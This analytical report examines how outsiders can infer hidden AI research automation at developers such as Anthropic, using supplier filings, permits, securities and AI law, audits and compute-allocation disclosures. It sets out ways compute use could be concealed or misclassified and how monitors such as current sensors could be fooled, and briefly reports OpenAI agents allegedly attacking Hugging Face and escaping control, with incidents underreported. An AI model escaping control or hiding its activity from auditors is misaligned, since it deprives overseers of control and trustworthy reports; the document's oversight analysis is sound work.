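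A cloud provider as large as Google can serve even a customer like Anthropic without its public figures revealing it. Google publishes its cloud backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but not yet received, as a single total of hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer can hide much less from the provider itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. A rival may therefore know more about a developer's computing capacity than any regulator does.

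Specialist firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out chips, and SpaceX now rents out capacity in data centres it built for its own AI. These firms have fewer customers, so a large one is harder to hide in their accounts. A listed company generally has to disclose when one customer supplies a tenth or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

When a developer leases a site, the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the developer installs its own chips. In May 2026 Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that was moving into data centres, announced a lease in Texas worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Hut 8 would describe the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company". Investors could infer that the tenant was able to pay, which was probably what they most wanted to know.

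A financing vehicle is a company set up to borrow money, buy chips and lease them to a developer. Its lenders need to know who will pay the rent, but the public may not find out. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom, which designs AI chips, was seeking $60–70 billion of senior debt and perhaps $30 billion more of riskier debt, and that it was unclear which AI projects the money was for. By early November a $63 billion vehicle for Anthropic's chips, backed by Broadcom, had become public, and its size suggests that it was the same deal.

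| Arrangement | What it can hide from the public | What is hard to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | The user's name, the amount and the purpose | The provider's total backlog and its construction |
| Chip-rental firm | The name, the purpose and changes in the terms | That one customer supplies much of the firm's revenue |
| Leased site | The name, the purpose and the type of chip | The location, the power supply and the rough size |
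| Financing vehicle | The name and the purpose | The size of the debt and who guarantees it |

### What suppliers disclosed about Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test of how much suppliers disclose, because it published no securities filing until October 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 filings by others with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings and contained nothing about compute, but a few came from Anthropic's suppliers.

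SpaceX disclosed the most. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, but gave no price. Two weeks later SpaceX published its prospectus. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II nearby, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

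The price had stayed private for 14 days. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to about $45 billion, but that overstates Anthropic's commitment. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, the notice period could begin after three months, so Anthropic had firmly committed to only six months of payments. Those would total $7.5 billion at the full price, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee at first, so its firm commitment was less than a fifth of the $45 billion.

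On July 6, the data-centre landlord TeraWulf issued a press release naming Anthropic as the tenant in a 20-year lease in Hawesville, Kentucky. The lease covers about 401 megawatts, and TeraWulf expects about $19 billion in revenue from it (TeraWulf, 2026). The securities filing that Cape Fear Advisors cites gives the same term and size. The first capacity will arrive in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, so the lease doesn't show how much research Anthropic could automate in 2026.

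In a filing about a financing vehicle with roughly $35 billion of debt, Broadcom disclosed that it was guaranteeing $29 billion for "a customer", according to Cape Fear Advisors. But Broadcom (2026), in a press release with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, named Anthropic as the company whose expansion the money would support. The investors' law firm, Milbank (2026), also named Anthropic and said the chips were for "training and inference", which covers nearly everything a developer does with a chip. Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) had described the talks a month before the announcement, citing unnamed sources.

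An observer who searched only securities filings would have missed CoreWeave's deal with Anthropic. CoreWeave announced the deal in April, and the press valued it at about $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings that year.

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest compute suppliers, gave the least detail in their filings. Press reports put Amazon's deal at nearly $100 billion and Google's at up to a million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. Neither company gave an amount for Anthropic's compute in its filings, so a total of only the contracts that suppliers had priced in public filings would have left out the two biggest. Amazon did report figures for its investment in Anthropic, including a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its shares in the company.

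### What Anthropic's own figures added

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments make it possible to check the earlier picture.

| Supplier | Public by mid-July 2026 | Anthropic's figures in October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nearly $100 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars | $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and up to $120.5 billion in total |

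Press reports were about right on Amazon's deal, but their SpaceX figure was only 40% of the eventual monthly price, mostly because the companies had signed more agreements and changed the old ones. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that SpaceX reported little of this. SpaceX's filings stopped naming Anthropic after June. Its August report attributed 19.5% of quarterly revenue to "Customer B", and its October report attributed 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion ($1.68 billion a month). A reader who guessed that Customer B was Anthropic could have worked out that the rent had risen. Bloomberg confirmed the guess on October 29, 86 days after the August report.

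The exit terms also changed. In May, SEC staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts in full. SpaceX answered that it did not depend on the contracts, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. By October, neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX's later reports mention only an initial period of "a number of months", which fits both the old and new terms, so an outsider relying on SpaceX alone would not have known that they had changed.

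Anthropic did not fully control the timing of its own disclosure either. It had submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus on June 1. Details of the draft, including a compute bill of up to $750 billion, became public on October 20, six days before the official version (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

That total was one of several. Forlini calculated $542–567 billion from the October 26 version, in which Anthropic had left the overall figure blank. The November 2 amendment gave it as $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a further rise eight days later. Part of the increase was new business, since Rijo notes that the commitment to Google alone grew by $6.8 billion in a week, but the rest seems to come from differences in what each total includes.

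None of these totals measures capacity well. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, depends on conditions or can be cancelled. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda does not get a lease on its building. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is more useful, because most of it is firm. It is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute, so Anthropic's capacity will probably grow a lot that year.

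Anthropic also did not name the source of its expensive short-term compute. It bought $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter, almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but does not claim that the two purchases are the same. If they were separate, Anthropic would have spent about $10.0 billion on them, slightly more than its entire compute bill of $9.9 billion, which also had to cover Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Unless Anthropic and SpaceX recorded the costs very differently, most of the short-term compute must have come from SpaceX, and an observer who missed the overlap would have counted the same chips twice.

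### Sites, permits and unfamiliar names

The Kentucky site shows what the public can learn about a building before anyone names its tenant. TeraWulf announced in February 2026 that it had bought a closed aluminium smelter, and about 200 people came to a public meeting that month. In March its subsidiary Justified DataPower signed a contract for up to 482 megawatts of electricity. The power company, Big Rivers, filed the contract with the Kentucky Public Service Commission on April 14, according to the commission's *Order* (2026).

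The subsidiaries' names did little to hide their connection to TeraWulf. Another TeraWulf company, Raylan Data, signed the lease with Anthropic. A stranger wouldn't recognize either name, but the title of the regulator's case describes Justified DataPower as a subsidiary of TeraWulf, and the public case file (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026) contains a noise study under Raylan's name. Somebody who had found the case could connect all three companies in a few minutes.

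Big Rivers and TeraWulf asked the regulator to keep some documents confidential, but neither tried to hide the amount of power. Big Rivers wanted to protect its projections of costs and bills and its emergency procedures, though it admitted that it had mistakenly left some of this material readable in the public version. TeraWulf's *Motion for Confidential Treatment* covered only two environmental assessments of the site.

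Other records also pointed to the site. TeraWulf listed permits for managing stormwater, withdrawing water and building on the Ohio River's floodplain, and it expected to need 800 to 1,000 construction workers. But satellite images reveal less when a developer reuses an old factory than when it builds on a field. The smelter already had a large grid connection, so an observer looking for new power lines might have seen nothing unusual.

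Anthropic's name became public 154 days after TeraWulf announced the purchase. In a response to the regulator's staff, TeraWulf had referred only to "our ultimate tenant". TeraWulf may not have had a final tenant for much of that time, so it was not necessarily hiding the name. Still, the regulator's review of a contract with the landlord had gone on for nearly three months without the tenant being named. WEKU (2026) reports that residents objected to the project over electricity bills, pollution and water, and that the regulator approved the contract on August 21. Neither the objections nor the approval depended on what the tenant would do with its chips.

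Some local governments promise confidentiality to companies that build data centres. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Midlothian, Texas, had approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre belonging to Sharka LLC, a four-month-old company. Officials would not say until two months later that Google was behind it. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. It gave up after 13 months, and the figures showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Confidentiality delayed the release of Google's name in Midlothian and its water use in The Dalles, but residents of both places could still see the buildings.

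Researchers can count the cooling units on a roof in pictures taken from above and estimate how much heat, and therefore power, the building is designed to handle. Thermal images can also expose a false account of how much equipment is running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images of Colossus 1 taken from an aircraft. The mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were running, but the images showed heat coming from at least 33, though they couldn't show what the chips were being used for.

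### Why the workload stays hidden

A customer's request and a research agent's request may go to the same model on the same chip, requiring the same kind of calculation, using about the same power, and adding the same amount to the supplier's bill. The difference is which account sent the request, which the developer records in its own logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes a way to separate internal use from customer use that starts from companies' logs.

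The daily pattern of electricity use is a weak clue. A site serving customers in only one region might use less power at night, while a site full of AI agents would not. But a developer serving customers worldwide would also have a flatter pattern, and any developer can fill quiet hours with training or other work that can wait.

A developer's statement about what a particular site is for reveals less than it seems to. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the SpaceX capacity would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive. Even if that is entirely true, serving subscribers from Memphis could free an equal amount of capacity at Google or Amazon for research agents. Anthropic can make this switch more easily than most companies because it has software that moves work among its suppliers and their different types of chip. To be useful, a statement would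 have to cover all of the developer's compute.

Several companies may also share a building. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a contract under which Google would pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. It estimates that Anthropic was renting another 95,000 at Colossus II, out of about 550,000 there, while SpaceX trained its own models on the site. A photograph of the roof could not show how the chips were divided. The contract creates another risk of double counting, because Google rents chips from SpaceX while selling capacity to Anthropic. Someone who added up every contract might count the same chip three times, once for each company.

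A new computing contract is therefore weak evidence of hidden automation. If we guess that 95% of developers hiding heavy automation would sign a large contract in a given year, and that 85% of other developers would, then a contract raises a 10% estimate of heavy hidden automation only to about 11%. Finding no new capacity would lower the estimate to 3.6%, and observers could put some trust in that finding because so many chips would be hard to hide.

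### How wrong outside estimates can be

Outsiders often have to estimate the number of chips from the amount paid, and the price per chip varies widely. In June, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,800 per chip. Google was to pay about $8,400 per chip each month, presumably in part because some of Anthropic's chips were older. Someone who knew only Google's bill and applied Anthropic's price would have estimated that Google was getting 239,000 chips, when the actual number was 110,000.

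Better information can reduce the error. The robonomics estimate of 95,000 chips for Anthropic at Colossus II was close. SpaceX's final prospectus gave 325,000 across both sites, and subtracting the 220,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 105,000.

Power figures have a smaller error but can still mislead. The Kentucky site has a contract for 482 megawatts, which includes cooling and other overhead, and a lease for 401 megawatts of computing equipment. TeraWulf had also told the regulator to expect about 370 megawatts of compute capacity. An observer who treated all 482 megawatts as computing equipment would overestimate it by 20% compared with the lease, or 30% compared with the figure given to the regulator. None of these figures shows which chips Anthropic will install, and newer chips do much more work per watt.

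Shipments are useful for estimating the whole market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips were more powerful, so counting chips alone would have missed a good part of the growth. It is also impossible to tell from shipments whether Google, Anthropic or another customer ends up using the chips.

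Estimates of the compute used to train a particular model are even less reliable. On December 4, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. He put the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 at no more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes training after pretraining. As another user replied, Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

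An estimate could go so wrong because a developer can have so many chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that during training, a common rough assumption, then 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. Anthropic had the equivalent of a little over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have done that many operations in about three days. An outsider who guessed that it had used half of its chips for three months to train one model would have estimated 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, at least 16 times as many as most of its 2026 models took.

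Outsiders can't check Kaplan's figure, and it suits a company that wants to look efficient. But it is specific enough that an auditor or a former employee could contradict it. If he is right and estimates of Anthropic's total capacity are roughly correct, outsiders who overestimated the share used for training must have underestimated another use, such as serving customers, experiments or research agents. Outsiders can therefore count a developer's chips fairly accurately and still be badly wrong about how it uses them.

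The low figure also makes buildings less useful as evidence of a single training run. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing sites. At the same 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine and a half months. They would use around 13 megawatts, a tenth as much as the large data centre in the earlier example, and would be much easier to overlook. A whole automated research programme would be harder to hide, because developers use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

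### Whose silence each fact needed

By mid-July 2026, outsiders knew that SpaceX, TeraWulf, Broadcom, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon supplied Anthropic or were about to. They depended on different companies for the details.

| Fact | Who had to stay silent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The price of the first SpaceX deal | SpaceX | SpaceX published it after 14 days |
| The larger SpaceX deal | SpaceX | SpaceX left out the name and the new terms, but Anthropic published them |
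| The user of the Broadcom-backed chips | Broadcom, its lenders and their lawyers | Broadcom withheld the name in a filing but gave it in a press release |
| The tenant in Kentucky | TeraWulf | TeraWulf named Anthropic when it announced the lease |
| The size of the Google contract | Google | Google gave only a total, but Anthropic's draft leaked and its prospectus followed |
| What Anthropic uses the chips for | Nobody outside Anthropic | Outsiders still have only general statements |

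In three of the five cases where secrecy depended on a supplier's silence, the supplier revealed the fact. In the other two, the supplier did not disclose the figures, and the public learned them from Anthropic's draft or its prospectus. If Anthropic had stayed private and its draft had not leaked, outsiders might still have thought that it was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they exclude any contract that nobody has discovered. Most of these suppliers also did not want to hide Anthropic's involvement. TeraWulf called the lease a "landmark partnership", and a well-known tenant helps a landlord raise money. A developer that insisted on secrecy would have fewer suppliers to choose from and might have to pay more, but landlords sometimes agree to it, as Hut 8 did.

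On the scale of how hard each sign is to suppress, the identity of a single site's user is moderately hard to hide, since one landlord and a few lenders can sign confidentiality agreements. A large expansion of capacity, like the data centre rated earlier, is hard to hide, but a developer can easily conceal what it is for. Even if SpaceX, TeraWulf and Broadcom published every contract they have with Anthropic, outsiders would still have to ask Anthropic how many of the chips were running its research agents.

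## What the law makes a company disclose and what audits could check

No American or European law requires a developer to tell the public how many of its chips are running research agents. But a developer that chooses to talk about its research can face penalties for false statements, and sometimes for leaving out too much. A statement deserves more weight if lying would carry a large penalty or if someone independent has checked it.

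### Silence, partial truth and falsehood

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole in Ontario and struck very rich copper and zinc ore. It kept the find secret for months while buying the surrounding land. When newspapers reported rumours in April 1964, the company issued a press release that played them down and called any statement about the size of the deposit premature. Four days later it announced a discovery of at least 25 million tons. American courts accepted that the company had a good business reason for keeping quiet, but eventually found the press release misleading.

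Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, similarly bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, and statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a company that had denied merger talks three times while it was holding them. The court treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence, which would have been legally safe. It also held that whether an uncertain event is material, or important to investors, depends on both its probability and its size. Even a 10% chance that a developer is about to automate most of its research might therefore be material.

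The court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not break the part of the rule about misleading statements. Justice Sonia Sotomayor likened silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

| What the developer does | Example | Risk under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | It never mentions its research agents | Low, unless another rule requires the fact |
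| Tells part of the truth | It says that chips are scarce, but not that its agents use a third of them | Moderate, if investors would care about the missing part |
| Says something false | It says that its agents use almost no chips | High, if investors would care and the company knew better or was reckless |

In practice the risk in the second row is often small, because few investors would buy or sell shares over a post that blamed a usage limit on high demand. More specific statements carry more risk, so an observer learns more from a company that denies using customers' capacity for research than from one that cites high demand.

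The rule also covers private companies and claims that exaggerate automation. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said the true rate of automation was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases.

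### What changes when a company goes public

A private company has to be honest with the investors who buy its shares, but it publishes very little. To sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a material error or omits a material fact that the rules require, without proving that the company meant to mislead. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a good reason to question the company's account before it is filed.

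Once its shares are publicly traded, the company must report every quarter, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the reports. Its less formal statements also become riskier, because shareholders who lose money can sue over misleading statements in old blog posts and interviews.

None of these filings has to give the share of research that AI does, but a company must report its total research spending and describe known trends that are likely to have a material effect on its results. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) describes how American enforcement shifted after the dot-com crash from technical compliance towards whether companies' disclosures faithfully conveyed material information about their economic performance. Accurate accounts might therefore not protect a developer if AI agents were transforming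 its costs and its filings did not indicate this.

Companies can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about security problems in general terms when it already knew that a flaw had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and the company later settled for $350 million.

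Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If the company had already concluded that it was over the threshold, the word "may" would have created the same legal problem as in this case. The warning is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic had not reached that conclusion by November 2. It is weaker evidence that the company was below the threshold, because Anthropic decides when to finish its own assessment.

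### What California requires

The most relevant American law on AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk, normally every three months.

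Outside observers cannot read these summaries, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The summaries are also about catastrophe, which the law defines as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore file a complete summary without stating how much research its agents do.

California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new model, and it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company for research therefore does not trigger a report. Before SB 53, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws and found that in most of them "deploy" could reasonably cover internal use. SB 53 rules out that reading and deals with internal use separately.

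The compute threshold is another weakness. Anthropic has reported that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so those models may not count as frontier models under the law. Anthropic's figure and the law's threshold are comparable because both include training after pretraining. A developer could therefore run thousands of research agents on a model outside the law's main reporting duties. How to count compute is also open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns that technical ambiguities in the counting create loopholes in rules that depend on thresholds. For example, SB 53 counts the compute used for training and later modifications, but its definition does not mention the compute that another model used to write the training data.

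SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false figure for the share of code that AI writes. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while secrecy was worth $2 billion to the developer in the earlier example. If a single fine were the only cost, hiding would pay unless the risk of exposure were above 99.95%.

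The law lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, and investigators can ask for the original later.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's SB 53, the act is meant to prevent disasters, so a developer that speeds up its research without causing an incident has little to report.

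The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with part of the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models before putting that model on the European market. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, but it doesn't require them to publish how much of their research a model is doing. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the EU reports go to officials, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs.

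European penalties are much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. For a company with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If secrecy were also worth $2 billion, hiding would be profitable only if the risk of exposure were below roughly one in two.

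However, the Commission may have no right to ask about the most important models. Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. An explanatory passage in the act also exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes. A model used to run research agents in California for a year and never put on sale in Europe could plausibly fall outside the act on both grounds.

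| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Closest it comes to research automation | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | In force | Trends and risks that matter to investors | The public |
| SB 53 | In force | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Safety plans and serious incidents | The state, and the public in part |
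| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a law that the Commission can now enforce | A model's ability to automate research, as a source of risk | The EU's AI Office |

Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal how far research automation has gone, and that is still true. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but in November 2026 Dean and Larsen were still recommending SB 53 as a channel for new disclosures.

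### What an investigation got out of OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI shows what legal powers can add to voluntary disclosure. It began when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The state's attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

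No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, even though each of the 27 disclosures could have been true. Whether OpenAI could legally leave out the others would depend partly on what it said when it disclosed the 27. A company that describes 27 incidents as examples is in a better legal position than one that presents them as a full list. The same distinction matters when reading any disclosure about research automation.

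The investigators got a total that no journalist had, but little detail. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So even an official with subpoena power may need months, and perhaps a judge's help, to learn what a company knows.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, the state can seek $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In a case over surgical mesh, California courts made Johnson & Johnson pay about $302 million by treating individual misleading communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each. A false statement that reaches many customers could therefore cost a developer far more under this law than under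 SB 53.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Someone who knows only that agents now do most of the research would have trouble meeting that test. Toner and colleagues note that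 most older whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but not reports of practices that are alarming but legal.

Staff can also report possible securities violations to the SEC. Companies may not stop anyone from doing so, even with a confidentiality agreement, and the SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. Any employee who saw executives tell investors that automation had barely begun, when internal figures showed the opposite, could report this. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged such reports.

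These protections make leaks to officials more likely than leaks to the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents and employee reports they receive. These summaries may give outsiders an early hint that something has changed.

### A public account of compute

Dean and Larsen have proposed a disclosure that comes much closer to covering research automation. Each developer would keep a database of everything its chips do. The entry for a research job would list the chip-hours, the person responsible, the code and data, and any agent that started the job.

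The developer would then convert the compute from its different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. Work that improves a model's capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. About every two weeks, the developer would publish the share of compute that went to each purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to checking for misuse, 4% to other research, and 2% to serving customers in conversations that the developer later uses for training. The remaining 7% is idle.

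The database would show how much of the research AI was doing, which these shares would not. In the two invented versions of Anthropic's accounts given earlier, agents used 10% and 60% of the research compute. An auditor could add up the compute used by jobs that agents started and by the agents' own inference, then publish the total as a percentage of all research compute. Outsiders would learn more about automation from that percentage than from any figure the law now requires.

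Each report would also describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If 10% of that compute had really gone to capabilities research, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. If readers recognised such a project only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would be about 79%. If only 2% of the compute were misclassified, the chance would be 45% even with perfect recognition.

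Dean and Larsen want companies to include these reports in the framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or in reports that a stricter law demands. They also want each report to state that the company has not misclassified research or moved it to outside computing. A company that had done either would then be making a false statement, where before it could have said nothing. Executives might still lie or not know what their staff were doing, but Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who has to publish such a claim to want to check it first.

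### How large the error might be

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Dean and Larsen are less confident about the allocation. They think the basic version of their proposal would fail if a company were under strong pressure to misreport, as one might be if governments used the figures to enforce a slowdown. They argue that more auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. This is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

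Whether 6% is good enough depends on the use. If it means six percentage points of all compute, it hardly matters for a company that reports using 64% for capabilities research. But Dean and Larsen have also considered capping such research at 15%. Under that cap, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says an auditor has to confirm that the compute in the records was used as the company claims, and that the records don't leave any compute out. Suppliers can help with the second check because they have their own records of what they delivered. If Google, Amazon and SpaceX billed a developer for 100 million chip-hours and the developer's database showed 90 million, the auditor would have to find out what happened to the other 10 million.

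For the first task, auditors might measure the chips themselves. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor to record the electric current a chip drew over 23.4 hours. A program learned to recognize the current drawn during permitted work, which here meant inference and idling. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, including when the operator tried to disguise the training. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

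The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so auditors would need a way to combine or filter them. The program also depends on honest recordings of permitted work at the start. When the operator trained a model during those recordings, the program could miss later training without giving any sign that something was wrong. Even a perfect version would only separate training from inference, so auditors would still need the company's records to tell whether the inference was serving research agents or customers.

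### Auditors inside the company

Someone who works inside the company can compare its records with what its staff do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would give auditors the same access as privileged employees. It suggests that staff interviews might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it recommends having auditors as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors spend months at the company and may interview its staff.

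The certificates that developers hold today involve much less. Anthropic and OpenAI both meet an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check only whether certain management processes exist, as Bodkin and colleagues explain. A voluntary standard for outside evaluators doesn't require access to the development process or the people who do the work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of check, which they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor chooses an important piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The audit is meant to keep humans in control, but the results would also be evidence about automation. Researchers who cannot explain an experiment they supposedly designed probably left most of it to an agent. Good answers would be less informative, since a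 diligent researcher can study an agent's work well enough to explain it.

An auditor's access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what the auditor can publish. After Anthropic's redactions, METR's conclusions about the company were still much better than an outsider's guess, but readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of following its reasoning.

Even so, an audit can make a company's denial more credible. Suppose 95% of companies without heavy hidden automation would state that agents use less than a fifth of their research compute, and 90% of companies hiding heavy automation would state the same. The statement would then lower a 10% estimate of hidden automation only to 9.5%. If a good audit cut the share of hiding companies that would make the statement from 90% to 10%, the estimate would fall to about 1.2%. These percentages are guesses, but nearly all of the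 reduction in this example comes from the audit.

### Reporting to governments in confidence

Companies may be more willing to give sensitive figures to officials than to the public. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They consider four of their fourteen metrics good candidates for it: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry.

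An industry total hides less in AI than in most industries because there are so few leading developers. Suppose three companies of equal size report that agents use an average of 40% of their research compute. A company whose figure is 20% can work out that the other two average 50%. The public would learn only the 40% average, which is still useful but wouldn't show whether one company was far ahead.

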